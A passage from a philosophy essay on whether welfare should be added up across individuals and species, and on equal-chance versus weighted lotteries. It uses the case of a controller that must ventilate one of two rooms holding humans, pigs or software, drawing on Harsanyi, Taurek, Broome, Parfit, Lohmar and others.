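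A small case shows why adding follows. Suppose one coin toss gives a good life either to a human or to a pig, and nothing to the other. A second toss gives a good life either to both or to neither. The human has a 50 per cent chance of a good life with either coin, and so does the pig. By the third assumption, the two tosses are equally good overall. By the second, the overall value of a toss is the average of the values of its outcomes. If V is the overall value of an outcome,

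½ V(human only) + ½ V(pig only) = ½ V(both) + ½ V(neither)

Setting V(neither) at 0 and doubling both sides gives

V(both) = V(human only) + V(pig only)

So the value of two good lives is the sum of their separate values. The full theorem covers any number of individuals and all levels of utility. It gives overall value as a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each u is an individual's utility and each a is a fixed weight.

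The square-root rule conflicts with the third assumption. Suppose that a guaranteed life at 0.5 is exactly as good for a woman as a coin toss between 1 and 0. If she is the only one affected, the assumption implies that the two prospects are equally good overall, but the square-root rule values the guaranteed life at 0.71 and the toss at 0.5. A prioritarian can reject the assumption, or can reply that Harsanyi's utilities measure how individuals rank gambles, which need not match how well their lives go. A sum of utilities might then be a sum of square roots of welfare. Peter Diamond rejected the second assumption instead, arguing that a fair draw can be better than an unfair one with equally good outcomes.

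The three assumptions together don't imply the result in variant (iii). If every being's utility runs from 0 to 1 on its own scale, the a's are the moral weights, and the theorem doesn't determine them. They could be 1 for a human and 0.5 for a pig, or 1 and 0.001. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of beings, so it doesn't cover choices about who will exist.

*Aggregation and the structure of value* derives summing welfare across both people and time from two principles. One is that it can't matter in itself how different lives line up in time. The other is, roughly, that one world can't be better than another unless it is better during some period. The paper adds that both principles assume a lot about the structure of value. This matters for the digital mind in variant (iv), because if no common scale relates its feelings to ours, there are no quantities to add.

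### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objects to adding up welfare by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets more welfare from every resource than the rest of us together would get from it. Anyone who maximizes total welfare would have to give the monster everything we have, which most people think we shouldn't do.

Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, thinks we can doubt that intuition. By stipulation, the monster gains more than all humans combined, so one could say that human interests can outweigh the monster's and fail to only because there are too few of us. This is true under the sum rule, since a large enough human population would win, but under a rule that ignores numbers we could never outweigh the monster.

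### A lifeboat full of dogs

In Tom Regan's lifeboat case, from *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), four humans and a dog are in a boat that can carry only four of them. Regan says the dog should go overboard, and that this would still be true if there were a million dogs.

Regan thinks dogs have the same inherent value as humans and the same right to respectful treatment, but that death harms a human more because it closes off more sources of satisfaction. He combines this with two principles, which *Animal Rights* (Rowlands, 2009) also discusses. Under the miniride principle, when the possible harms are comparable, we should override the rights of the few rather than the many. Under the worse-off principle, when one individual would suffer a much greater harm than any of the others, we should spare that individual, whatever the numbers. Regan's controller therefore saves the five humans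 in variant (ii) and presumably the one in variant (iii).

To test this, suppose the human in the boat has an incurable illness. If she has forty years left to live, no number of dogs can outweigh her. But if she has little enough time left, her death becomes comparable to a dog's. Regan would then save the many over the few, so two dogs would be enough to outweigh her, even though no number would have been enough if she had slightly longer to live. Regan can say that the boundary is vague, but the controller still has to put it somewhere, and a few weeks of someone's life expectancy could then decide whether a million dogs live or die.

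### Basic and minor interests

Donald VanDeVeer and Paul Taylor ranked kinds of interest instead. In "Interspecific Justice" (1979), VanDeVeer divided interests into basic ones, such as food and air; serious ones, which a being can live without but would be much worse off for lacking; and peripheral ones. He also took into account how complex each being's psychology is. In his view, we may put a human's basic or even serious interest before a pig's basic interest, because the human has much greater mental capacities. We may not do the same for a human's peripheral interest, so a slightly nicer shampoo can't justify killing the pig.

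VanDeVeer's principle compares two beings at a time, which is a problem when a decision affects many. Suppose a woman will lose her sight unless we use up a drug that would otherwise save a million pigs from a fatal disease. Because sight is a serious interest, she may come first in a comparison with each pig, however many pigs there are. VanDeVeer could add a rule about numbers, but he would then have to say how many pigs' lives outweigh one person's sight, and a ranking by kinds of interest doesn't provide that number.

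Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), gave humans no such advantage. *Species Equality and Moral Theory* sets out his premises that humans belong to the Earth's community of life, that nature is a system of interdependence, and that other living things also pursue a good of their own. He doesn't claim to deduce anything from these premises, only that anyone who accepts them will find it unreasonable to believe humans are superior. Since he holds that plants also have a good of their own, he extends equal concern well beyond sentient beings.

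Taylor puts the basic interests of wild animals and plants before minor human interests such as fur coats and ivory carvings. He makes an exception for some non-basic projects that people value very highly, such as a museum, if they do as little harm as possible. This ranking works when one side has much less at stake, but in variant (iii) both sides need air to live. Taylor asks us to share fairly when basic interests clash, but the controller can't split the supply, so this doesn't help it decide.

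### Headaches against a life

Many philosophers want to add up welfare in some cases but not in others. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, introduces the idea with two choices. In the first, you can save either a million people from becoming quadriplegic or one person from dying. In the second, you can either cure a zillion headaches or save one person from dying. Those who would help the million in the first and the one person in the second accept partial aggregation. In T. M. Scanlon's terms, paralysis is close enough to death in severity to be relevant to it, so enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but a headache is not, so no number of headaches can.

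Defenders of limited aggregation disagree about why small claims don't count against much larger ones. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, lists several of their explanations, using the example of a lost finger against a death. Frances Kamm thinks that even taking the finger into account would disrespect the dying person. Victor Tadros thinks we would normally have a duty to save the finger, but the threat of death defeats that duty. Alex Voorhoeve argues that nobody may prefer saving their own finger to saving a stranger's life. Hart observes that all these explanations start from the personal perspective. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also starts there, and tries to justify partial aggregation to each individual without directly counting the people on each side.

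To apply Voorhoeve's test to a shrimp, we ask what it would be allowed to prefer if it could weigh its life against a human's. It would be hard to blame the shrimp for preferring to live. If that preference is allowed, its life is relevant to ours, and enough shrimp could outweigh a human. But if you may count your own welfare at most a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's, a shrimp's life might contain too little welfare to justify the preference. The answer depends on whether we measure the shrimp's loss against our lives or against its own.

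### Lohmar on low-welfare species

Lohmar asks this question about what he calls low-welfare species, whose members have a capacity for lifetime welfare at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. An animal with half our range doesn't count as low-welfare, but one with less than 0.1 per cent of it does. The pigs in Room B are far above this limit, while a summer worker bee is probably below it. The bee lives for about six weeks, so at Rethink Priorities' median for bees, its lifetime range is roughly 0.01 per cent of that of a human who lives to eighty.

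He begins with an argument for always putting human lives first. A being can't gain more than its welfare range allows, so the greatest possible benefit to a bee is tiny compared with saving a human life. If no number of comparatively tiny benefits can outweigh a large one, no number of bees can outweigh a human. The headache case seems to support the premise about tiny benefits, because the natural explanation of why headaches don't count against a life is that they are so much smaller.

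Lohmar rejects the premise by imagining a species as far above us as we are above bees, perhaps because its members live enormously long lives or feel everything much more intensely. Saving a human is a tiny benefit compared with saving one of them, so the premise implies that no number of human lives could outweigh one of theirs. Suppose we can either benefit one of these beings, who gains a million times as much as a human could, or spend the same resources on a billion humans. Under the premise, we would have to help the one being, even though helping the humans does a thousand times as much good in total. Nozick's monster, by contrast, at least produced more good from our resources than we would have.

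Lohmar needs only a very weak claim. He can allow that one such being should come before a million humans, as long as there is some larger number of humans it should not come before. He also sees little reason to suspect bias, because we know of no species far above us and so gain almost nothing if he is right. He mentions that sentient AI systems might one day be such a species, but thinks this idea is too unusual to have shaped our intuitions.

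Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient to reply that benefits become relevant above some absolute size, with human lives above it and bees' lives below it. Members of the higher species would presumably put the threshold where benefits start to seem large to them, which is above anything a human could gain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same difficulty in a status threshold just below humans, but here it arises for people who appeal only to the size of benefits.

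### Fairness and empathy

Lohmar gives two arguments of his own that bees can outweigh humans, since rebutting one argument for putting humans first doesn't establish this. The first is that always putting humans first would be unfair. In a world like ours, we can nearly always use our money to save human lives, for instance by giving it to an effective charity. If a human life always comes first, we should never spend anything on low-welfare animals, however many of them we could help. Lohmar adds that we perhaps shouldn't even take a minute to let a trapped bee out of the room, since spare minutes add up to enough time to help a human. He calls this extreme discrimination, and compares it to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare. People with headaches, by contrast, have no complaint of discrimination when we save someone's life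 instead of curing their headaches.

The argument will not persuade people who deny that we owe animals fairness, and it is incomplete even for those who accept that we do. It seems unfair that the bees never get anything. But we could reserve a small share of our resources for low-welfare animals and still refuse to let any number of bees outweigh a human in a single emergency. This would answer the complaint about fairness without establishing Lohmar's conclusion, which is about what can outweigh a human life.

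The second argument starts from the animal's point of view. A mouse's greatest joy may be faint by our standards, but it is still a high point in the mouse's life. An insect's life is far shorter than ours, but it is all the insect has. Lohmar accepts that such animals may be unable to see their lives this way, so he asks what view would be appropriate for a being with so little to gain. He thinks it would be arrogant to treat the greatest goods in such a life as irrelevant whenever our own greatest goods are at stake.

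### The bee and the headaches

Both arguments suggest measuring a benefit against everything its recipient could ever have. By that measure, saving the life of a bee or a human is a very large benefit, while curing a headache is a small one. But the relative measure fails when used alone. Suppose curing one human headache does exactly as much good as saving one bee. The headache is trivial in a human life, and the bee's life is everything to the bee. Under this measure, the headaches would be irrelevant, and we should save the bee even if every human had a headache. Lohmar thinks this is plainly wrong.

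He therefore combines the two measures. A benefit is relevant to a competing benefit if it is large enough by comparison, either in absolute terms or relative to what each recipient could have.

| Could enough of these outweigh one of those? | Absolute size | Relative size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches against a human life | too small | too small | No |
| Headaches against a bee's life | large enough | too small | Yes |
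| Human lives against a high-welfare life | too small | large enough | Yes |
| Bees' lives against a human life | too small | large enough | Yes |

Lohmar would measure a benefit against the individual's own range of welfare where that differs from the range of its species. Some severe disabilities leave a person with very little capacity for welfare, so relief from a headache could be one of the largest benefits that person can ever receive. He would count such relief as relevant even when weighed against a life. He leaves open whether a headache should also count for more when someone with a normal capacity happens to be very badly off.

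He calls the proposal tentative and says that neither fairness nor empathy is a conclusive argument. The combined test also does less for bees than it may seem to, because it determines only whether they count, not how many are needed. If we add up relevant benefits by size, a choice between lives has the same result as under the sum rule. If each bee's benefit is a hundredth of one per cent of the human's, it would take more than ten thousand bees to outweigh one human. In variant (iii) the controller would save the pigs.

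### Always aggregate?

Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that every form of partial aggregation faces a dilemma, and that we should therefore add up welfare in every case, even when the harms are as minor as headaches. He extends Patrick Tomlin's argument about what happens when people join the groups we could save.

Hart restates the dilemma with hospital wards. Suppose one death matters as much as two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers, but lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death. Ward A has one dying man and Ward B has a thousand people about to lose a finger, so we should help Ward A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia join Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb join Ward B. Some partial views match the strongest claims first. On these views, the five limbs outweigh the one death and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred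 cases of paraplegia, so we should switch to Ward B. But Ward A gained more patients than Ward B, with more serious injuries. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can imply this switch.

A partial view can avoid the switch by staying with Ward A, but then its verdicts depend on how the hospital groups its patients. Suppose the dying man is on one ward and the five patients who would each lose a limb are on another. On this view, we should save the five patients' limbs. In a separate choice between a hundred patients facing paraplegia and a thousand facing the loss of a finger, we should save the fingers. But if the hospital then merges the two wards we chose, and merges the two we didn't, we have to reverse both choices and save the dying man and the hundred facing paraplegia.

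Hart thinks defenders of partial aggregation can accept this reversal. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together, and claims may interact in the same way, because a death makes the fingers irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect, though, since good teammates change how a player performs, whereas merging two wards changes nothing about anyone's finger. People who already believe that a death makes smaller claims irrelevant will expect the reversal, but those who doubt it will see the reversal as evidence against that belief.

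### When choices repeat

When we face the same kind of choice repeatedly, always helping the person with the most at stake can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents an argument by Derek Parfit about a community of just over a million people. Each time we act, we can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. A single minute seems trivial, so we choose the year each time until everyone has had a turn. Each person has then gained one year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, each would have gained a million minutes, or about two years.

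This is a strong argument for adding up welfare among humans who take turns in each position, but it doesn't apply to choices between humans and bees. No human is ever in the bees' position, so always saving the human leaves no human worse off.

Wu describes a case, built on Horton's examples, in which nobody takes turns. Suppose saving twenty arms outweighs saving one life, and saving twenty fingers outweighs saving one arm, but saving one life outweighs saving thousands of fingers. You know you will face three choices, each between the inhabitants of two different islands.

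| Day | You save | You leave |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

You follow the rule in every choice, but by Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when you could have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers.

Wu, who defends partial aggregation, replies that a series of permissible choices need not add up to a permissible whole. Suppose you like coffee and tea in such different ways that an extra dollar wouldn't settle the choice between them. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. Neither choice is a mistake, but you end up with one of each drink and two dollars less than if you had chosen the other option both days.

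Wu may well be right about the drinks, but losing two dollars harms only the person who chose. On the islands someone else dies, and you knew on Monday what would happen.

Lohmar's combined test has the same problem. Suppose a million bees outweigh a human, and ten headaches outweigh a bee. On Monday we save two million bees rather than two humans. On Tuesday we cure 40 million headaches rather than save four million bees. On Wednesday we save one human rather than cure 80 million headaches. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many humans and bees and cured twice as many headaches. Someone who writes one rule for thousands of buildings chooses the whole series at once, so she can't treat each day separately. The sum rule would never leave her with less of everything, but she would have to accept that enough headaches outweigh a human life.

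## The argument for an equal-chance lottery

The sum rule treats five deaths as a greater loss than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, asks who suffers this greater loss. Suppose the drug belongs to David, who needs all of it to live, and someone urges him to give it to the five strangers because five deaths would be far worse than one. Taurek expects David to ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for David, and each stranger's death is worse for that stranger. No one loses five lives, since each stranger loses only one and the group isn't a further person.

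This is an argument against a duty to save the five, but not yet for tossing a coin. Taurek thinks that someone who merely knows and likes David may give him the drug for that reason alone. As Henning points out in *From Choice to Chance?*, a rescuer who may follow a personal preference can't also have a duty to draw lots. Taurek has a separate reason for tossing a coin. He can empathise with each of the six and doesn't want any of them to die, and a toss gives each a fifty-fifty chance, which seems to him the best way to express equal concern and respect. He would toss the coin even if fifty people were on the other side.

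Barnett, in *Save the Five*, divides Taurek's followers into "randomizing Taurekians", who require a draw, and "simple Taurekians", who let the rescuer save either group. Simple Taurekians compare the case to a choice between two strangers, one of whom is happier or will live longer. Most people think the rescuer may save either of them, and simple Taurekians think the same about a choice between one stranger and five.

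On a recent reading, Taurek's main contribution is the contrast he draws between people and things, rather than either claim. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either five or one, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. But he cares about a stranger's arm because the stranger will miss it. On this reading, Taurek was right that we shouldn't add up people's losses as we add up the value of objects, but he overlooked the possibility that fairness sometimes favours the larger group.

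### Broome's argument from fairness

Taurek says little about why equal chances show respect, but Broome's theory of fairness offers a reason. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when we should choose people at random, and he develops his alternative in later work. For variant (i), with one human in each room, the argument runs as follows.

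1. Each of the two people has a claim to the air, meaning that the controller owes it to that person.
2. The two claims are equally strong.
3. The controller can't meet both.
4. Fairness requires the controller to meet claims in proportion to their strength.
5. When nobody can divide a good, an equal chance of getting it is a partial substitute for an equal share.

If the controller is going to save somebody, the fairest way to choose is an equal-chance lottery. It gives each person the same chance of being saved, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of their claim.

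The qualification about saving somebody is needed because, by premise 4 alone, the fairest option would be to leave both rooms without air, since both claims would then be equally unmet. Broome doesn't recommend this, because it would be worse for one person and better for nobody. He thinks a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh fairness.

The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to attack Harsanyi's theorem. Let V be the overall value of one of the two people surviving, whichever it is. Under Harsanyi's second assumption, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, so a coin toss is worth ½V + ½V = V, the same as always ventilating Room A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the person in Room B "a fair shake". Harsanyi replied that the chooser should be indifferent.

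Broome and others propose keeping both the averaging and the coin toss by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. Surviving after a fair draw is then a different outcome from surviving because the controller always favours Room A. If the unfairness makes the latter worse by some amount u, a toss is worth V and favouritism is worth V − u. This also explains why the controller should toss only once. If a toss were better than any certain outcome, there would be a reason to toss again after each result, and nobody would get air. But the proposal works only if u is greater than zero, which Broome must show from his five premises.

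### What a lost chance is worth

Henning attacks premise 5. Suppose several hungry people need a single can of food, and a charity hands each of them a can opener before deciding who gets the can. Each has a reason to want an opener, because without one they couldn't eat if they won. It would still be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got an opener. In the same way, we all want a chance in a lottery, but it doesn't follow that having had a chance benefits the losers.

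In another of his examples, adapted here to the two rooms, a woman in Room B knows that the controller will either toss a fair coin or ventilate the room that someone wrote on a slip of paper last week. She doesn't know which room is on the slip. As far as she knows, she has a 50 per cent chance of surviving either way, so she has no reason to pay for the coin toss. Someone who thinks the chance itself is a benefit has to say that the coin toss gives her both a 50 per cent chance of survival and the further benefit of having that chance, which counts the same thing twice.

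Suppose she now becomes 51 per cent confident that the slip says Room B. If she cares only about surviving, she should hope for the slip. But if an equal chance had enough value of its own, the coin would still be better for her, even though she would think it more likely to kill her. Her attitude after losing a toss also suggests that she cares about surviving rather than about the equal chance itself. If the controller cancelled the result and offered a new draw with a 10 per cent chance of winning, she would accept at once and wouldn't miss the 50 per cent chance she used to have.

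These examples make a good case that a chance of survival is worth only the survival it may bring. They are less damaging to Broome than they appear, because treating people fairly doesn't always make them better off. A teacher who fails two essays by the same standard treats both pupils fairly and benefits neither. Broome could say that equal chances are a form of equal treatment, whatever they are worth to the loser. He would then need another reason to think that the controller must equalise chances. The slip of paper also leaves both occupants with equal expectations, and it isn't obvious what the person whose room isn't on it can complain about.

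### Keeping out favouritism

A more modest defence of tossing a coin is that it keeps bad reasons out of the decision. A controller's dislike of foreigners can't affect a fair toss. The political theorist Peter Stone, following Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, calls this the "sanitizing" function of a lottery.

Henning accepts that the controller should keep out prejudice but denies that this requires equal chances. In one of his examples, a variant of a case from Kornhauser and Sager, the rescuer rolls a 365-sided die to pick a date and saves whoever has the next birthday after it. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, their chances are about 98 and 2 per cent, but prejudice plays no part in the choice. Henning thinks the rescuer may even simply pick someone, perhaps the person in the brightest shirt, as we do when we ask a stranger in a crowd for the time.

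In *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count*, Sanders (1988) draws on a 1980 discussion with Taurek and reports that he saw the coin toss as a fair procedure, not an expression of indifference. On this view, it would be wrong to save a man because he has a red sweater and red is your favourite colour. Liking red isn't a prejudice against anybody, so Taurek must have wanted the toss to do more than prevent prejudice.

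We can test what we want from a coin toss by supposing that, just afterwards, everyone learns the coin was so heavily weighted that the loser never had a chance. The controller believed it was fair, so no favouritism affected the result. Many people will still think the loser has a complaint. Henning shares this intuition but distrusts it, and he asks whether a lifeboat captain with no coin on board is bound to act wrongly. That question is easier to answer than he suggests, because a duty to use a fair method could lapse when none is available, just as a duty to phone for help lapses when there is no phone.

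His argument about prejudice is stronger. A sexist controller's bias will probably lead him to judge a man's claim stronger than a woman's, so he won't toss a coin at all. If we distrust controllers too much to let them pick without a lottery, we should also distrust their judgement of whether the claims are equal, and then we would have to draw lots even when one person seems to need the air far more.

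For an institution that makes many such choices, Henning prefers a quota. A run of coin tosses might happen to save mostly men, whereas a quota can require officials to save as many women as men and let them choose freely within that limit. A quota guards against the biases someone has thought to list, but a coin also guards against those nobody has noticed. Tossing a coin takes little effort, so an institution could reasonably use one even if fairness doesn't demand it.

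### Hens, infants and software

On Broome's account, Premise 1 can apply to animals that don't understand probability. Suppose there is a hen in each room. Neither hen knows what a coin is, and the loser will never learn that she had a chance. This would be a serious objection to extending the premise beyond humans if each hen's claim were to a chance. But on Broome's account her claim is to the air, which she needs, and the controller gives each hen a chance only because he or she can't divide the air.

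The cases of infants and unconscious patients support this answer. If a hospital has one incubator and two equally ill newborns, drawing lots between them seems as fair as it would between adults. Adults may take some comfort from knowing that nobody's prejudice decided the matter. Babies can't, but we don't think this weakens their claims. If Henning is right, a lost chance is worth nothing to an adult either.

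But this shows only that a being needn't understand a draw to have a claim. Hens might lack claims for some other reason. Someone could hold that we owe air to the newborn because she will one day be able to reason, and to the unconscious patient because he had plans before the accident, but that nothing similar is true of a hen. On this view, the farmer needn't be fair to his chickens. Anyone who agrees with Butlin and Lappas that we owe it to any being that can suffer to reduce its suffering has a reason to reject this view, at least where pain is at stake.

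Taurek's reason for caring about strangers may also apply to hens. A stranger's loss matters to him because the stranger minds it, and Sanders suggests that sentient creatures in general may suffer losses of this kind. A hen with a broken leg certainly seems to mind the pain. It is less clear that she minds the prospect of death or has any idea of it. Someone who shares Taurek's outlook could therefore be confident about tossing a coin to decide which of two hens gets the painkiller, but less confident about tossing one to decide which hen lives.

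Another defence of lotteries does seem to require understanding. If you and I both want the car this afternoon, we can agree to toss a coin for it, and the loser gives up their claim. A hen can't agree to that. Rescuers usually can't ask castaways to agree either, so the defence has to appeal to what the castaways would have good reason to accept. A trustee could accept a draw on the hen's behalf. Henning doubts that even humans have such a reason, because they would gain from agreeing to a coin toss only if they feared that the rescuer would otherwise give them worse odds, and consent given out of that fear is given under duress.

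A language model can explain the odds of a coin toss better than most adults, but this doesn't give it a claim, just as failing to understand them doesn't deprive a newborn of one. Whether Broome's argument covers software depends on whether anything can go well or badly for the software and, if so, whether we owe it anything. If the software in Room B has no interests, a fair coin halves the human's chance of survival without benefiting anyone. One practical advantage of an equal-chance lottery between the rooms is that the controller needn't know whether the computer is running one mind or a hundred, since Room B gets a 50 per cent chance either way.

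### When one side has more at stake

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects both steps by which Taurek reaches his denial. One step moves from what David may do to what we may do. Parfit agrees that David may keep his drug, but only because David would lose his own life by giving it up. Taurek needs the permission to cover anyone who could help David. In response, Parfit supposes that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Taurek's principle would then allow us to save the man's arm and let the stranger die, even if we would lose nothing by saving the stranger, and few people would accept that.

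The other step is the claim that suffering doesn't add up across people. Parfit points out that we understand such sums within one life. Fifty minor headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine, although no single headache is as bad. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, and nobody has to feel the total for it to exist. Sanders replies that a long series of headaches is so bad partly because it wears one person down. That is a fair point about headaches, but it doesn't show that a second sufferer adds nothing. Parfit also denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern, because the rescuer counts each person once and five people therefore count for more than one.

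Parfit thinks that when two strangers would each die and only one can be saved, tossing a coin gains something and loses nothing. If one stranger would lose their life and the other an arm, he thinks a toss would give the second a chance of keeping the arm, but at too great a risk to the first. When the choice is between one life and five, a toss would save only three of the six people on average, and he thinks the case for it is again outweighed. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, reaches the same verdict. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between one and five, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good of doing so overrides fairness.

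A coin toss may not be the fairest choice in that case. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman argued in 2006 that the rescuer should come as close as possible to an equal division, and that saving the five comes closer than saving the one. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.17 if the five survive and 0.83 if only the one does. The variance is the same either way, so the argument depends on how we measure inequality. If the argument succeeds, someone who refuses to add up losses can still have a reason to save the larger group.

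Sanders grants Taurek that losses to different people don't add up, but argues that the numbers still count. In his example, a pilot has lost control of a spaceship full of explosives. It will destroy a planet of ten billion people unless she fires a rocket that diverts it into a capsule with one astronaut aboard. On Taurek's view, she should toss a coin. Sanders replies that besides the loss *to* each person there is the loss *of* each person, since people are worth saving for what they are. Taurek's conclusion follows only if the second loss never counts, and he gives no independent argument for excluding it. Sanders thinks it always counts, but suggests that readers who still want to toss a coin for one against five could decide by the numbers only above some threshold.

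Lawlor thinks that when two groups are large and nearly equal, such as a million people and a million and one, the value of giving everyone a chance may outweigh the one extra life. This is an attractive compromise, since a coin toss gives a million people a chance they would otherwise lack. But it assumes that the chance itself has value, and Henning's examples cast doubt on that.

### Batman and the lost form

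Bradley objects that a rule of equal chances gives unstable results. The Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol, and tells Batman that he will divide them at random into a pair and a single hostage. Batman must state on a form which group to save. Before the division, choosing the pair gives each hostage a two in three chance of surviving, while tossing a coin would give each one in two. Someone who wants everybody to have the greatest possible equal chance therefore chooses the pair. The Joker then puts Alice and Bob together and Carol on her own, loses the form, and asks Batman to fill in another. Under the same rule, he should now toss a coin.

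Bradley thinks it absurd for Batman to change his answer. Batman knew at noon that somebody would end up alone, and all he has learned since is that it is Carol. At noon she wanted the pair saved as much as anyone did, so her position at one o'clock is bad luck and not mistreatment. Bradley uses a larger version of the case to argue against Lawlor's compromise. If there were two million and one hostages, the compromise would have Batman choose the larger group at noon and toss a coin an hour later.

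A defender of the coin can say that learning who will die changes what Batman should do, because he now has to justify his choice to Carol. Barnett tests this reply with a case in which six people are numbered 1 to 6 and someone rolled a die yesterday. The person whose number came up is now alone on a small island, and the other five are on a bigger one. The rescuer doesn't know the result and can send a ship to only one island.

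Barnett first imagines a choice that affects only one of the six. One button saves person 1 if the die showed a 1, and the other saves that person if it showed anything else. The rescuer should obviously press the second button, which gives person 1 a five in six chance instead of one in six. Barnett then imagines a separate pair of buttons for each of the six. Pressing the better button for everyone has the same result as sending the ship to the bigger island. Each of the other 63 combinations leaves somebody with a one in six chance when the rescuer could have given them five in six without affecting anyone else's survival.

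The rescuer could deliberately press the worse button for person 1 and the better one for the rest. All six would survive if the die showed a 1, which might appeal to people who want to leave no one with a complaint. If it showed any other number, two people would die instead of one. Barnett thinks it would be wrong to treat person 1 this way just to have a chance of saving everybody.

So a rescuer who doesn't know who is on which island should save the five. Barnett then asks what she would have to learn for that duty to disappear. If she lists the six alphabetically and finds out that the second person on the list is on the small island, that is hardly enough to let her leave five people to die. Full names and photographs don't seem to help either. The most promising answer is that she would need detailed knowledge of the six people's lives. But then Taurek's view would no longer cover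 the rescue of strangers, the kind of case he proposed it for.

This is the best of the arguments for saving the five, because it doesn't add up losses across individuals. It also fits variant (ii) closely if the controller knows only the headcount for each room. But it doesn't apply to variant (iii), where the controller knows that the human is in Room A and the pigs are in Room B, so saving the pigs would not give the human her best chance.

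### One human against one human

In variant (i), tossing a coin has no downside as long as it doesn't delay the air. One person survives whichever room is chosen, and the toss excludes any undetected prejudice the controller may have. Henning's objections count only against calling the toss a duty and blaming someone who simply picks. His examples make that duty doubtful, but because the toss has no downside, even the possibility that fairness requires it is reason enough to program the controller to do it.

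The argument becomes weaker when the claims are unequal, because premise 4 then counts against tossing a coin. If, without the controller's help, one person would lose her life and another a finger, giving both the same chance treats a weak claim as though it were a strong one. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that Broome's theory then calls for a weighted lottery, in which the stronger claim gets the better chance.

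In variant (iii), an equal-chance lottery gives each pig the same chance as the human. If a pig's claim is half as strong as hers, that is more than its fair share. If pigs have no claims in Broome's sense, the controller has no reason of fairness to draw lots, though the pigs' welfare still counts towards the total good. If their claims are as strong as hers, the three pigs outnumber her, and on Broome's view the greater good of saving them could outweigh the fairness of tossing a coin. The people with the best reason to toss a fair coin between the human and the three pigs are therefore those who think a pig's claim to air is as strong as a human's and who, like Taurek, don't think the numbers matter.

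## Lotteries weighted by numbers or by moral weight

Someone can agree with Taurek that the person in Room A should have some chance of living, and with Parfit that five people count for more than one. In variant (ii), a controller who accepted both views could roll a die and ventilate Room A on a 1 and Room B on any other number.

### Tickets for groups and tickets for people

Under Frances Kamm's procedure of proportional chances, the controller gives each room a chance equal to its share of the total number of people. With m people in one room and n in the other, the chances are m/(m + n) and n/(m + n).

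Jens Timmermann proposed a different procedure in *The individualist lottery* (2004). Everyone gets one ticket, and the controller draws one winner, then saves that person and anyone else in the same room. In variant (ii), five of the six tickets belong to people in Room B, so Room B again gets the air five times out of six. The two procedures give the same chances when nobody belongs to more than one group, because each ticket then counts towards exactly one group.

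Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, quotes Timmermann's remark that Kamm's lottery and his own are "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent". In Kamm's lottery a group wins, whereas in Timmermann's one person wins and her companions live because the air is going to their room anyway. Timmermann's version suits people who, like Taurek, refuse to add up the losses of different people.

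| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional or individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Always save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The philosopher Iwao Hirose, who thinks we should hold neither lottery, gives the averages for both in *The New Taurek Problem*. The weighted lottery saves two thirds of a life fewer, on average, than always choosing the larger group. If the smaller group has m members and the larger has n, the average loss is m(n − m)/(m + n), which is always less than m.

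### Whether each person makes a difference

The main argument for weighting the draw is that each person's presence should affect what the rescuer does. Kamm and Scanlon use this idea against Taurek. If we were about to toss a coin to decide which of two strangers to save, and then noticed a third beside one of them, Taurek would have us toss it as though the third person weren't there.

Always saving the larger group has a similar fault, as Adams points out. With one person on one side and three on the other, we save the three, and we still do so if a second person joins the one. Under a proportional lottery, the newcomer raises the smaller group's chance from 1/4 to 2/5.

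Scanlon accepts that a weighted lottery takes account of everyone, but he still prefers to save the larger group. He compares holding a lottery at this stage to reshuffling cards after the deal. Ben Saunders, who defends weighted lotteries, replies that the comparison works only if somebody shuffled the cards in the first place. Suppose a ship breaks up, and chance decides which of its five sailors ends up alone in the water while the other four reach a lifeboat. If rescuers always save the four, each sailor starts with an 80 per cent chance of living. If they hold a proportional lottery, each starts with 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, so all five would have voted against it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a fisherman who always goes out alone, because he never had a chance of being one of the four.

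Scanlon could answer that a general policy covers fires and drug shortages as well as shipwrecks, and that the fisherman will sometimes be in the larger group. That is a good answer when everyone involved is human, but not for variant (iii), where the human could never have been one of the pigs.

### Hirose's objections and Saunders's defence

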